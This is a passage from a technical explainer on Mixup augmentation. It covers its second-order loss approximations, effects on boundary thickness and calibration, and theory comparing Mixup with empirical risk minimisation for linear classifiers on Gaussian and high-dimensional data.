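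Both expansions are accurate for the gentle slope. The true Mixup loss has its minimum at a slope of about 3.5, and the expansion around the shrunken points has one at about 4.0. The expansion around the training points has no minimum and, like the ERM loss, keeps falling towards zero as w grows. Its penalties contain the factors p − y and p(1 − p). Once the predictions are confident, these factors shrink towards zero faster than the slope grows. In the expansion around the shrunken points, the shrunken label of 0.875 penalises confident predictions. Carratino and colleagues note that label smoothing keeps predictions away from 0 and 1, which keeps the gradient penalty active.

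The approximation error is larger when the segment between paired examples is longer, because the error depends on how much f changes between an example and its mixed points. It is also larger when α is large, because mixed points then tend to lie near the midpoint of the segment, where derivatives at the training point predict the loss poorly. *MixupE* extends the expansion to derivatives of every order and concludes that keeping the remainder small may require very many of them.

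A small α reduces the approximation's absolute error but not its error relative to the penalties. As α tends to 0, E[s²] approaches α/2 and E[s³] approaches α/3, so the omitted terms shrink at the same rate as the ones that remain. Mixing becomes rare, but the blends that do occur can still be even. In the journal version of their paper, Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2022) write that their approximation becomes exact as the amount of mixing falls and that the one by Zhang, Deng and colleagues does not. They describe that limit as α going to infinity, but α going to infinity gives the strongest mixing. As α goes to 0, both approximations converge to the ERM loss.

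The approximation has a separate problem with networks that use ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. These networks are piecewise linear, so their Hessian is zero almost everywhere and R₃ disappears, but the bends between the linear pieces still affect the Mixup loss. In the two-point example, suppose f is −5 on the left and 5 on the right, with a narrow, steep ramp at 0. The gradient is zero at both training points, so R₁, R₂ and R₃ are all zero and the approximate loss is 0.007. The true Mixup loss is about 0.63, because many mixed points with nearly even labels get confident predictions.

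### What the penalties imply for the boundary

The gradient terms favour logits that change slowly near the training points, which should make probabilities change more gradually between classes and thicken the boundary. This inference also needs the full loss or the shrunken labels because, as the ramp example shows, a function can be flat at every training point and steep at the boundary. The implicit penalties are also not always strong enough. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports that Mixup settings with strong robustness to corrupted images can have much worse calibration (agreement between confidence and accuracy), and that an explicit gradient penalty substantially reduces the calibration error.

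As with temperature scaling, a gentler slope need not move the boundary. The boundary moves only when the penalties are stronger in some directions than in others, as they are because of Cᵢ, or when the model cannot lower its slopes without also changing where f crosses zero.

Curvature is where the language of penalties is most likely to mislead. In two dimensions, the curvature of the boundary at a point is

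κ = |tᵀHt| / ‖∇f‖

where t is the unit vector along the boundary, and H and ∇f are the Hessian and gradient at that point. R₃ involves the Hessian at the training points, in all directions, and without the division by the gradient. For f = k(x₁² + x₂² − 1), the boundary is a circle of radius 1 with a curvature of 1, whatever the value of k. Reducing k from 1 to 0.1 makes the Hessian ten times smaller but leaves the circle as it was. Conversely, f = x₁ + x₁³ has a perfectly straight boundary at x₁ = 0, although its second derivative is nonzero on both sides. A ReLU network with R₃ = 0 can have a polygon with hundreds of sides as its boundary. Nothing in the three terms limits the region count either, because they contain no information about what f does far from the training points.

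The penalties also do not guarantee a larger margin. Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression on centred data with every training example correctly classified, the approximate Mixup loss is at least as large as a second-order approximation of the adversarial loss, which is the loss after the worst perturbation up to a given size. Lowering the Mixup loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the adversarial loss. The size of the perturbation for each example is E[s] times a quantity that cannot exceed the example's distance from the boundary. With α = 1, the perturbation is at most a third of that distance, which is too small to change the example's predicted class. The theorem therefore concerns confidence under small perturbations and does not show that Mixup moves the boundary away from the data.

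### A bound on overfitting

Zhang, Deng and colleagues also use the penalties to explain why Mixup might generalise better. Their argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. To compute it, one assigns each training input a random sign, finds the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the signs, and averages that agreement over many draws. A class with low complexity cannot fit random labels well, so its training loss is a more reliable guide to its test loss.

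The theorem covers generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, with logit θᵀx (θ is now the vector of weights). For centred data, the penalty in their derivation is proportional to the average of p(1 − p) times θᵀΣθ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. They consider all weight vectors for which the expected value of this product is at most γ, and they prove that the complexity of this class is at most

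max{(γ/ρ)^¼, (γ/ρ)^½} · √(rank(Σ)/n)

The number ρ comes from an assumption called retentiveness. It requires the average of p(1 − p) to be at least a value that depends on ρ and the spread of the logits, so the classifier cannot be confident on almost all inputs. The assumption holds whenever the weights are bounded. If the inputs and labels are also bounded, then with high probability the gap between test and training loss is at most a constant times this complexity, plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n.

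The rank of Σ is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. Zhang, Deng and colleagues compare their result with an ordinary penalty on ‖θ‖², for which the same technique gives √(d/n) instead of √(rank(Σ)/n), where d is the number of input features. If images with 3,072 values varied in only 50 directions, the Mixup bound would be about eight times smaller. Oh and Yun object that the advantage is pronounced only when the intrinsic dimension of the data is low. The two bounds are equal if the inputs vary in every direction. Because the rank includes even directions with tiny variance, a little independent noise in every pixel would remove the advantage. Both bounds are also upper bounds, so the higher one does not prove higher complexity.

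The theorem applies only loosely to Mixup as people use it. Its derivation divides each mixed input by λ to simplify the penalty, but this changes the method. The journal version of *On Mixup Regularization* points out that the analysis then applies to inputs of the form xᵢ + (1/λ − 1)xⱼ. The coefficient of the resulting penalty is (α + 1)/(α − 1) for α above 1 and infinite for α of 1 or less, the range that the original Mixup experiments used on clean image data. The theorem correctly bounds the class of functions it defines, but it does not show that Mixup training selects a function from a small class of this kind.

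*Why Mixup Improves the Model Performance* (2020), a separate analysis of linear classifiers, concludes that Mixup reduces complexity less as the training set grows. Neither result shows where the decision boundary lies.

### Rescaling at test time

If Mixup fits shrunken inputs to shrunken labels, then test inputs are on the wrong scale. Carratino and colleagues propose correcting this after training. Shrink the test input towards the training mean by the factor θ̄, compute the network's output, and stretch the output back:

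prediction(x) = ȳ(1 − 1/θ̄) + (1/θ̄) f(x̄ + θ̄(x − x̄))

For a classifier, f is the vector of logits. With balanced classes, ȳ adds the same constant to every logit, which does not change the probabilities. Dividing by θ̄ is then temperature scaling by a factor fixed in advance (4/3 for α = 1), which sharpens the probabilities. Only shrinking the input can move the boundary, and it expands the boundary away from the mean by a factor of 1/θ̄. In the x² example, the correction moves the Mixup boundaries from ±0.46 to ±0.69, close to the ERM boundaries at ±0.71.

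The correction has no effect if the data are centred and the network satisfies f(ux) = u f(x) for positive u, because the two scalings then cancel. ReLU networks without intercepts have this property. Networks used in practice usually have intercepts or similar constants, so the correction still has some effect.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, rescaling generally improved the accuracy and calibration of Mixup-trained networks. On ImageNet with α = 0.5, average accuracy rose only from 77.66% to 77.80%, while the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.071 to 0.028. Rescaling thus changed the probabilities much more than the predicted classes. With α = 0.25, the calibration error rose slightly, from 0.024 to 0.029. The same rescaling always made networks trained with ERM worse, which supports the view that it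 corrects something specific to Mixup.

Rescaling did not bring the same benefit on images with artificial corruptions such as added noise. On the corrupted version of ImageNet, again with α = 0.5, it lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 47.2% and raised the calibration error from 0.079 to 0.110. On the corrupted CIFAR images, standard Mixup's advantage over the rescaled version grew with the severity of the corruption. The derivation assumes that test data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it gives no reason to expect rescaling to help on corrupted images.

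## How gradually predictions change across the boundary

The most common claim about Mixup is that it makes class probabilities change almost linearly between classes, whereas ERM makes them change abruptly. The mixed labels directly train the classifier to change its predictions linearly, and the slope penalties in the second-order expansions favour gradual change. Zhang and colleagues first illustrated the claim on a two-class problem in the plane and then tested it on photographs.

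"Linear" here describes the probabilities, not the logits. To match a label with a share λ of class A and 1 − λ of class B, the logit of A must exceed that of B by log(λ/(1 − λ)). This difference is 0 at the midpoint, 2.2 at λ = 0.9 and 4.6 at λ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as the input approaches the class A example. It is close to linear only from about λ = 0.3 to 0.7. *Position* (2026), a paper on research methods, proposes plotting logits against the mixing weight on real datasets and expects them to vary roughly linearly. If a network matched the mixed labels perfectly, its logits would not vary linearly near the ends of any segment.

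### Predictions between training images

Zhang and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and procedure, one with ERM and one with Mixup. They then gave both networks the same blends of random pairs of training images. They counted a miss when a network assigned a blend to a class that neither original belonged to, such as frog for a blend of a cat and a truck. The Mixup network had fewer misses. The gradients of its output with respect to the input also had smaller norms between the training images.

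The Mixup network had trained on blends of this kind, so the result mainly confirms that it learned what it was trained to do. The gradient norms are also weaker evidence for a linear transition than they seem. If the probability of A falls from 1 to 0 along a segment without ever rising, its average steepness is one divided by the segment's length, whether the fall is gradual or abrupt. For the average gradient norm to be lower, the probability must rise and fall less often, start and end at less extreme values, or change less in directions off the segment.

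A more direct test compares a network's output on a blend of two inputs with the same blend of its outputs on the originals. Medina and colleagues measured this gap for four large ERM-trained networks on CIFAR-100, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. For every network the gap was largest at λ = 0.5, with peaks between 3.1 and 4.7. The peak for ConvNeXt-Large was 3.65. A network could reach that value by giving an even blend a probability of 0.99 for one of the two classes and 0.0002 for the other, or by confidently predicting some third class. In either case, the probabilities are far from linear.

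Medina and colleagues then trained small networks on blends to reproduce the large networks' outputs. The small networks' peak gaps were 0.3 to 0.8 lower, so most of the nonlinearity remained. The small networks had a different architecture and learned from another network's outputs instead of mixed labels, so this is not a clean comparison of Mixup with ERM.

Chaudhry, Jayasumana and colleagues (2022), in *When does mixup promote local linearity in learned representations?*, compared the two methods on one architecture, using pairs of held-out test images. They applied the same kind of test to each layer after scaling its outputs to unit length. With 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images, Mixup made the first layer and the final logits more linear than ERM did, but several intermediate layers less linear. Because the scaling removes the overall size of the logits, which largely determines how steeply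 the probabilities change, these results give little information about the width of the transition.

### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measure that width as a distance in input space. Take two inputs, x_r and x_s, that the model assigns to classes i and j. Let x(t) = t x_r + (1 − t) x_s be a point on the segment between them, and let g(x) = pᵢ(x) − pⱼ(x) be the gap between the two class probabilities. For a chosen range from a to b, the boundary thickness is

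Θ(a, b) = E[ ‖x_r − x_s‖ ∫₀¹ 1{a < g(x(t)) < b} dt ]

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, so the integral is the fraction of the segment on which the gap lies in the range. Multiplying by the segment's length turns this fraction into a distance, and the expectation averages over pairs. Yang and colleagues mostly use the range from 0 to 0.75. With two classes, this range runs from a tie between the classes to a probability of 0.875 for the leading class.

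For a linear classifier with two classes, the thickness has a simple formula. Let the probability of the first class be 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + c))). It reaches 0.875 where w·x + c = log(0.875/0.125) = ln 7, or about 1.95. A step of length d perpendicular to the boundary changes w·x + c by ‖w‖d, so

Θ(0, 0.75) = ln 7 / ‖w‖

With ‖w‖ = 10, the thickness is about 0.19. Dividing both w and c by 5 reduces ‖w‖ to 2 and raises the thickness to 0.97. The boundary does not move, because w·x + c is still zero at the same inputs.

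In the earlier example with one training point at −1 and one at 1, a function that matches every mixed label has a thickness of 0.75. The logistic model with the lowest Mixup loss has a slope of about 3.5 and a thickness of 0.56. Under ERM the loss keeps falling as the slope grows, so the thickness tends to zero.

The formula assumes a segment that is perpendicular to the boundary and long enough to cover the whole range. A segment tilted 60 degrees from the perpendicular would double the measured thickness. Yang and colleagues therefore use a training image as x_r and an adversarial example made from it as x_s. They make the adversarial example by changing the image in small steps towards a randomly chosen other class, so the segment crosses the boundary more directly than a line to another photograph would.

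### A theorem about exact solutions

Yang and colleagues also prove that, for two classes, a function with exactly zero Mixup loss has the largest possible minimum boundary thickness (Proposition A.1). They sum the thickness over all pairs of examples with different labels, using a range of g with fixed width 1/c, where c is an integer above 1. The minimum is the thickness in whichever range of that width makes the function's boundary thinnest. Making this minimum as large as possible is called minimax thickness.

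The proof takes one segment at a time and divides the possible gaps, from −1 to 1, into 2c ranges of equal width. The parts of the segment that fall into different ranges do not overlap, so their shares add up to at most 1, and at least one share is no larger than 1/(2c). A function that changes linearly from one class to the other puts exactly 1/(2c) of the segment into each range, so no function can make the smallest share larger. With c = 2, for example, the linear function puts a quarter of the segment into each of the four ranges, while a classifier with an abrupt jump puts almost none of it into the middle two.

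A function with the best worst-case thickness may not have the thickest boundary for a given range. For example, a function whose gap stayed at 0.5 along most of the segment would have a thicker boundary than the linear function for the range 0 to 0.75. Yang and colleagues also point out that the solution is not unique. A function that changes linearly from one class to the other, back again and across once more has the same thickness, but it crosses the boundary three times instead of once.

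"Exactly zero Mixup loss" means that the predictions equal the mixed labels at every point of every segment. It cannot mean zero cross-entropy, since Liu and colleagues' lower bound is 0.25 for two balanced classes and α = 1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a function matching every label may not exist, as in the earlier example with class A at 0 and class B at 1 and 3. They also say it is unclear whether an approximate solution attains minimax thickness, or whether minimising the cross-entropy version of the loss is equivalent to maximising thickness. Real networks match the labels only approximately, so the theorem gives reason to expect thicker boundaries from Mixup but does not guarantee them.

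### Thickness in trained networks

Yang and colleagues measured thickness on CIFAR-10 for several architectures, including ResNets, VGGs and a DenseNet. They trained each network in one of three ways: with Mixup, with standard weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights) or with no weight decay. For each measurement, they used 320 images and evaluated the network at 128 evenly spaced points on the segment between each image and its adversarial example. The boundary was thickest with Mixup, thinner with standard weight decay and thinnest with no weight decay.

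The Mixup runs used only a fifth as much weight decay as the standard runs. Weight decay thickened the boundary in this experiment, so the difference probably made Mixup's boundary thinner than it would have been with equal settings. Yang and colleagues found the same order when they measured along segments between random pairs of images, but all the values were much larger, which they attribute to segments that cross the boundary at an angle.

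Boundaries became thinner each time the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its previous value, at epochs 100 and 150. This is probably because smaller steps let a network fit its training targets more closely, which under ERM makes the predicted probabilities change more steeply across the boundary. Thickness therefore depends on the training schedule as well as the loss, so a fair comparison needs networks at the same stage of training.

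Accuracy on corrupted images, such as those with added noise or blur, followed the same order as boundary thickness. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that thick boundaries make a classifier more robust. But thickness alone cannot be enough to make a classifier more robust. Temperature scaling can make a boundary several times thicker without changing any predicted class, so accuracy on corrupted images does not change. If Mixup improves that accuracy, it must also change where the boundary lies.

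Yang and colleagues' noisy mixup variant, which replaces some of the images to be blended with pure noise and gives the noise its own class, thickened the boundary further. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 78.5% with ordinary Mixup to 83.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 96.0% to 94.4%. The trade-off was much worse on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose by 1.2 points on corrupted images and fell by 6.1 points on clean ones.

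### Confidence and calibration

A thicker boundary lowers a classifier's confidence near it. In the linear example, an input at a distance of 0.3 from the boundary gets a probability of 0.95 when ‖w‖ = 10 and 0.65 when ‖w‖ = 2. The predicted class is the same in both cases, and which probability is better depends on how often such inputs belong to that class. If 90% of them do, the classifier with ‖w‖ = 10 is slightly overconfident and the one with ‖w‖ = 2 is badly underconfident.

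To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts test predictions into bins by confidence, the probability of the predicted class, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. The absolute value does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so *ADC-RANet* (2026) also reports a signed bias, the average confidence minus the accuracy. The paper studies image classifiers that have several exits and stop at an early one once they are confident enough, so overconfidence makes them stop on wrong answers. It uses Mixup in training because the original network was overconfident across its exits.

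In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) reported the first calibration gains from Mixup, on several image and text datasets. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ECE was 0.023 without Mixup and 0.019 with Mixup at α = 0.4. When they blended the images but gave each blend the full label of the nearer original, the calibration benefit disappeared. The benefit therefore depends on the label changing gradually, as the accuracy gain did in the similar experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

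However, in the same study, the ECE on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.10 with α = 1, although accuracy was almost the same as with α = 0.4. Overconfidence fell steadily as α increased, but beyond a certain point underconfidence outweighed the improvement. The shrunken labels described earlier explain this underconfidence. With ten balanced classes, the true class gets a label of only 0.775 on average for α = 1, compared with about 0.91 for α = 0.2 and 0.86 for α = 0.4. A classifier that gave every test image a confidence of 0.775 and was right 96% of the time would have an ECE of 0.185. Real networks are more confident on unmixed images than on blends, so their ECE is smaller.

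Thulasidasan and colleagues recommend values of α between 0.2 and 0.4, but the range that improves calibration varies between experiments. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* reports that a similar network on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 0.033 with ERM, 0.025 with α = 0.2, 0.114 with α = 0.4 and 0.147 with α = 1. These results come from a single random seed. The two studies also used different learning-rate schedules, and Thulasidasan and colleagues reported calibration at the epoch with the best validation accuracy, so comparing the studies does not isolate the effect of α. Both find poor calibration at α = 1, the value that the original Mixup experiments used on CIFAR-10.

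*On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gave further evidence that Mixup can worsen calibration. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) found that Mixup consistently worsened calibration when combined with each of three ensemble methods. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which lowers confidence wherever they disagree, and Mixup's soft labels lower it further. The paper proposes applying Mixup only to classes on which the model is overconfident. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) and *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) both treated underconfidence as a known problem of Mixup and tested their methods as remedies.

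Whether Mixup helps depends largely on how overconfident the model would be without it. Medina and colleagues give figures for small networks on CIFAR-100 that learned from the outputs of a larger one, with and without Mixup:

| Larger network | Confidence minus accuracy, without Mixup | With Mixup | ECE without Mixup | With Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | +3.5 points | +1.2 points | 0.040 | 0.020 |
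| ViT-B/16 | +4.7 points | +3.0 points | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| ResNet152V2 | +6.0 points | +4.8 points | 0.061 | 0.050 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | −3.1 points | −3.6 points | 0.031 | 0.036 |

Mixup lowered the signed bias in all four cases, because average confidence rose slightly but accuracy rose more. This improved calibration for the three overconfident networks and worsened it for the underconfident one.

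*When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2021) supports this with a proof that Mixup improves calibration in certain high-dimensional statistical models. According to *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024), the theory shows that the benefit grows with model size, particularly once a model has more parameters than training examples. A model that large can often fit every training label, which encourages overconfidence under ERM.

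Lower confidence is also more useful on unfamiliar images, where accuracy drops. In the Wasserstein study, Mixup with α = 1 raised the ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images from 0.033 to 0.140 but reduced it on corrupted ones from 0.176 to 0.124. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a network on the ten classes of STL-10, another photograph dataset, and used its confidence to tell test images of those classes from other inputs. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a familiar image gets a higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. Mixup raised it from 81% to 83% for photographs of unknown classes and from 73% to 96% for random noise.

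Comparisons of raw probabilities may still favour Mixup unfairly, because temperature scaling can correct much of ERM's overconfidence after training. *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained with Mixup are usually harder to calibrate with methods like this than models trained with ERM. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) also found that Mixup can be worse calibrated than ERM after temperature scaling is applied to both. A lower ECE before rescaling is therefore a poor reason to choose Mixup if the probabilities will be rescaled anyway.

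The case for Mixup is stronger when the classes overlap, so that the same input can belong to more than one class. Suppose the label is certain for half of all inputs, and the other half are equally likely to belong to either of two classes. A network that has memorised its training labels may be nearly certain of every prediction, although only 75% are right. If its confidence is the same on every input, temperature scaling can at best lower it to 0.75, which is too low for the first half and too high for the second. The ECE would then be zero because average confidence equals average accuracy, even though the predicted probability is wrong for every input.

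Chidambaram and Ge prove that, for a broad set of distributions with overlapping classes, temperature scaling of ERM models gets worse as the overlap grows, and with many classes it approaches the performance of random guessing. They also prove that a modified Mixup objective, which blends more than two nearby points, gives reasonably good calibration. In experiments on image datasets where they created overlap by corrupting some of the labels, Mixup was significantly better calibrated than ERM on several measures.

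## Where a linear boundary ends up

A boundary can become thicker without moving, as it does under temperature scaling. Linear classifiers are the easiest case for checking whether Mixup also moves the boundary, because their boundaries can be worked out exactly. With two classes and no intercept, the sign of the score w·x gives the predicted class, and the boundary is the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to w. The length of w affects only the boundary's thickness, so Mixup moves the boundary only if it changes the direction of w. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are, and is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

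### The direction that ERM finds

When a hyperplane can separate the two classes, the ERM loss has no minimum, and w grows without limit during training. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that the direction of w nevertheless converges. To state their result, replace each input of the second class with its negative, so that a correct classifier gives every example a positive score. After t steps of gradient descent,

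w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. An example's distance from the boundary is its score divided by the length of w, so the shortest such vector puts the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. This is the maximum-margin solution, and the examples with a score of exactly 1 are its support vectors.

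The preference for a large margin comes from the gradient, not from an explicit margin term in the loss. In the gradient, an example with a large score s has a weight of about e⁻ˢ. If two examples have scores of 5 and 10, the first has about 150 times the weight of the second. Once w has doubled in length, the scores are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. So late in training, the examples nearest to the boundary determine almost the whole update.

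Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the gap to that direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, so halving the gap requires squaring t. The limit also depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, has a different bias. If no hyperplane separates the classes, the ERM loss usually has a single finite minimum, and gradient descent converges to it, as *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) explains.

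### When Mixup finds the same direction

Chidambaram and colleagues consider the case in which every training example is a support vector. The maximum-margin vector then gives every example of one class the same score and every example of the other class the negative of that score. They prove that the Mixup solution has the same direction as this vector for any symmetric distribution of the mixing weight, so the choice of α does not affect the direction.

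The proof starts with one example from each class, with scores u and −v. Their blend has a score of λu − (1 − λ)v. Since λ and 1 − λ are equally likely, exchanging u and v leaves the average loss unchanged. The loss is strictly convex, so its only minimum must have u = v. The best common value depends only on the mixing distribution, so it is the same for every such pair. If the examples are linearly independent, a single w can give them all these scores, which minimises the loss for every cross-class pair at once.

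The proof leaves out blends of two examples from the same class, which is harmless only if the classes are the same size. The loss on these blends keeps falling as the scores grow, so training on them raises the scores. With equal classes and α = 1, both classes end up with scores of about 3.5 in absolute value, which matches the slope in the earlier two-point example. If one class has twice as many examples, its scores rise to about 3.75 while the smaller class stays near 3.5. With unequal classes, the Mixup and maximum-margin directions are therefore close but not identical.

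Every example tends to be a support vector when there are far more features than examples. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and have nearly equal lengths. If they were exactly so, adding up the examples, with the second class negated, would give a w with the same score on each of them. Chidambaram and colleagues take a precise condition from Muthukumar and colleagues, for n points with d independent standard Gaussian features: if

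d > 10n ln n + n − 1

then every point is a support vector with probability at least 1 − 2/n. A set of 100 examples needs at least 4,705 features, and the probability is then at least 98%. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 the condition would require about 5.5 million features, but each image has only 3,072 values.

Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that Mixup is not worth the extra computation where it provably gives the same classifier as empirical risk minimisation. This conclusion holds for the predicted classes but not for the probabilities. As in the two-point example, Mixup keeps w finite, so the boundary is thicker but in the same place.

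### Two Gaussian classes

Oh and Yun keep the number of features fixed and let the number of examples grow, using the two Gaussian clouds described earlier, centred at μ and −μ. Each cloud has covariance Σ/κ, and the squared length of μ equals the largest eigenvalue of Σ. Increasing the separability constant κ makes both clouds tighter without moving their centres, so they overlap less. The Bayes-optimal direction, Σ⁻¹μ, is the same for every κ.

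For example, let μ = (1, 1), and let Σ be diagonal with entries 2 and ½. The second feature is less noisy, so the optimal direction, (½, 2), gives it four times the weight of the first. This direction is 31 degrees from μ.

With unlimited data, ERM and Mixup would both find the optimal direction, so Mixup introduces no bias in this model and the two methods differ only in how much data they need. The scores of class 1 have mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw/κ. Because the logistic loss is convex, more variance at the same mean raises the average loss. The best w therefore has the smallest wᵀΣw for its mean score, which makes it a multiple of Σ⁻¹μ. The same argument works for blends, whose scores are also Gaussian for a given mixing weight.

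### The curse of separability

Oh and Yun prove that, for large κ, ERM needs a number of training examples that grows at least exponentially in κ. With fewer examples, the training set is linearly separable with probability at least 0.99, and gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction. The cosine similarity between that direction and Σ⁻¹μ is then below the midpoint between 1 and the cosine similarity of μ and Σ⁻¹μ. In the example, this midpoint is 0.93, so the boundary is more than 21 degrees from the optimal one.

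Once the second class is negated, all the training examples lie in a small ball around μ. The maximum-margin vector is a non-negative weighted sum of support vectors, so it also points roughly towards μ. The ball's radius shrinks as 1/√κ and grows only with the square root of log n. If κ doubles, the number of examples must be roughly squared to keep the radius the same. Oh and Yun call this the curse of separability, because the easier the classes are to separate, the harder it is to find the best boundary. Many hyperplanes then classify the training data perfectly, and almost no examples lie near the optimal boundary to distinguish it from the others.

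They also prove that a sample size exponential in κ² is enough for ERM, which leaves a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds. The lower bound does not apply if μ is an eigenvector of Σ, as when the clouds are spherical, because μ and Σ⁻¹μ then have the same direction.

The curse concerns the direction of the boundary, and a wrong direction costs less accuracy as κ grows. For the example, the error rates on new data are:

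| κ | Error with the optimal direction | Error with direction μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.2% | 18.6% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 0.00003% | 0.003% |

At κ = 10, ERM would need a very large sample to find the optimal direction, but finding it would prevent only about three errors in 100,000 predictions. Mixup's exponential saving in data therefore applies to locating the boundary, not to reaching a given accuracy. The direction could matter more if new data came from a different distribution, but the theorem does not cover that case.

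### Why Mixup needs fewer examples

For Mixup, a sample of order κ² is enough. If ERM's requirement grew exactly exponentially and were 1,000 examples at some κ, doubling κ would raise it to a million, whereas a requirement proportional to κ² would rise from 1,000 to 4,000. Oh and Yun's theorem also covers variants that weight inputs and labels differently, provided both weights favour the same example.

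Blends that share an example are dependent, so the standard concentration bounds do not apply. Oh and Yun divide the pairs into about 2n groups so that no two pairs in a group share an example, and then combine the groups. The resulting bound is about what n independent blends would give, so this gain does not come from having n² independent training points.

Mixup changes the length of the best w. In this model the true log-odds at x are 2κμᵀΣ⁻¹x, so with unlimited data the ERM solution is 2κΣ⁻¹μ, whose length grows in proportion to κ. The length of the Mixup solution stays bounded as κ grows. In the example, ERM gives the centre of class 1 a score of 5κ, which is 10 at κ = 2 and 50 at κ = 10. With α = 1 and a large sample, the Mixup score there approaches about 3.5 as κ grows.

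Mixed labels keep w short. A blend with a label of 0.5 and a score of s has the loss

½ log(1 + e⁻ˢ) + ½ log(1 + eˢ)

which is 0.69 at s = 0 and 5.0 at s = 10 or s = −10. A correctly classified real example with a score of 10 has a loss of only 0.00005. Under ERM, longer vectors reduce the loss on most examples, but under Mixup they become expensive as soon as some even blends get scores far from zero.

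The length determines how sharply the loss changes with direction. Each example contributes to the curvature of the loss in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability. At a score of 10 this factor is about 0.00005, so typical examples contribute almost nothing and the ERM loss is nearly flat around its minimum. Small differences in the sample can then move the minimum a long way. Oh and Yun's general bound on the sample size grows with the inverse square of the curvature, and for ERM their lower bound on the curvature shrinks exponentially in κ².

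Under Mixup, even blends of opposite classes also carry information about direction. The means μ and −μ cancel at the midpoint, which leaves only noise with covariance Σ/(2κ). For small scores, the average loss there is about

log 2 + wᵀΣw/(16κ)

The second term penalises directions in which the data are noisy, while uneven blends keep w·μ away from zero. Together, these effects push w towards the direction of Σ⁻¹μ. As κ grows, the penalty shrinks only in proportion to 1/κ, and the inverse square of this rate gives the κ² in the Mixup bound.

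Oh and Yun tested the prediction with ten features, choosing μ and Σ so that μ and Σ⁻¹μ pointed in different directions. They drew 500 training examples, ran 1,500 steps of gradient descent on the full sample, and repeated this 500 times with new samples. At κ = 0.5, ERM and Mixup both found the optimal direction. At κ = 2, ERM converged to a different direction, while Mixup with α = 1 stayed close to the optimal one. The theorems hold only for large enough κ and leave their constants unspecified, so one could not have used them to predict that ERM would fail at κ = 2 but not at 0.5.

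Further runs used more features, 20, and needed more examples. The κ² bound omits this dependence on dimension, so it does not imply that Mixup needs few examples when there are many features. Oh and Yun see a similar pattern outside the linear model, for a small network on sine-shaped data and for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, but their theorems do not cover those cases.

### How both results can hold

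Oh and Yun's experiment is far from meeting the condition under which Mixup and ERM agree. With 500 examples, the condition would require more than 31,000 features, and ten features are too few even for two examples.

When there are more features than examples, some w gives every training example the score that is best under the Mixup loss. Fitting the blends of one pair then doesn't worsen the fit to those of another, and w points in the same direction for any symmetric mixing distribution. With ten features and 500 examples, no w can give every example its best score, so the direction depends on how the loss trades off the fit to different examples. On separable data, the examples nearest the boundary determine that direction under ERM, while all the blends affect it under Mixup.

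The two theorems also use different standards. Chidambaram and colleagues compare Mixup with ERM, while Oh and Yun compare each method with the Bayes-optimal direction. The equivalence of Mixup and ERM in very high dimensions therefore does not show that either finds the best boundary. Chidambaram and colleagues draw their points from a single spherical Gaussian and assume no relation between inputs and labels, so there may be no better direction to find.

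Neither theorem directly covers training with an explicit penalty on the size of the classifier's weights. Such a penalty gives ERM a finite minimum even on separable data. Obi, Saito and colleagues (2025) use one in *Linearly Convergent Mixup Learning* with kernel methods, which fit linear classifiers after mapping the inputs into a larger feature space. They report that Mixup consistently improved predictions across several loss functions.

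### Mixing with masks

Some variants of Mixup copy parts of one input into another instead of averaging the two. CutMix, for example, pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas. Oh and Yun model such methods with a mask M of zeros and ones:

x̃ = M ⊙ xᵢ + (1 − M) ⊙ xⱼ

The symbol ⊙ stands for feature-by-feature multiplication, so each feature of x̃ comes entirely from one of the two examples. In the Gaussian model, masking needs even less data than Mixup. The sample size required to get close to masking's limiting solution does not grow with κ, but that solution can have the wrong direction.

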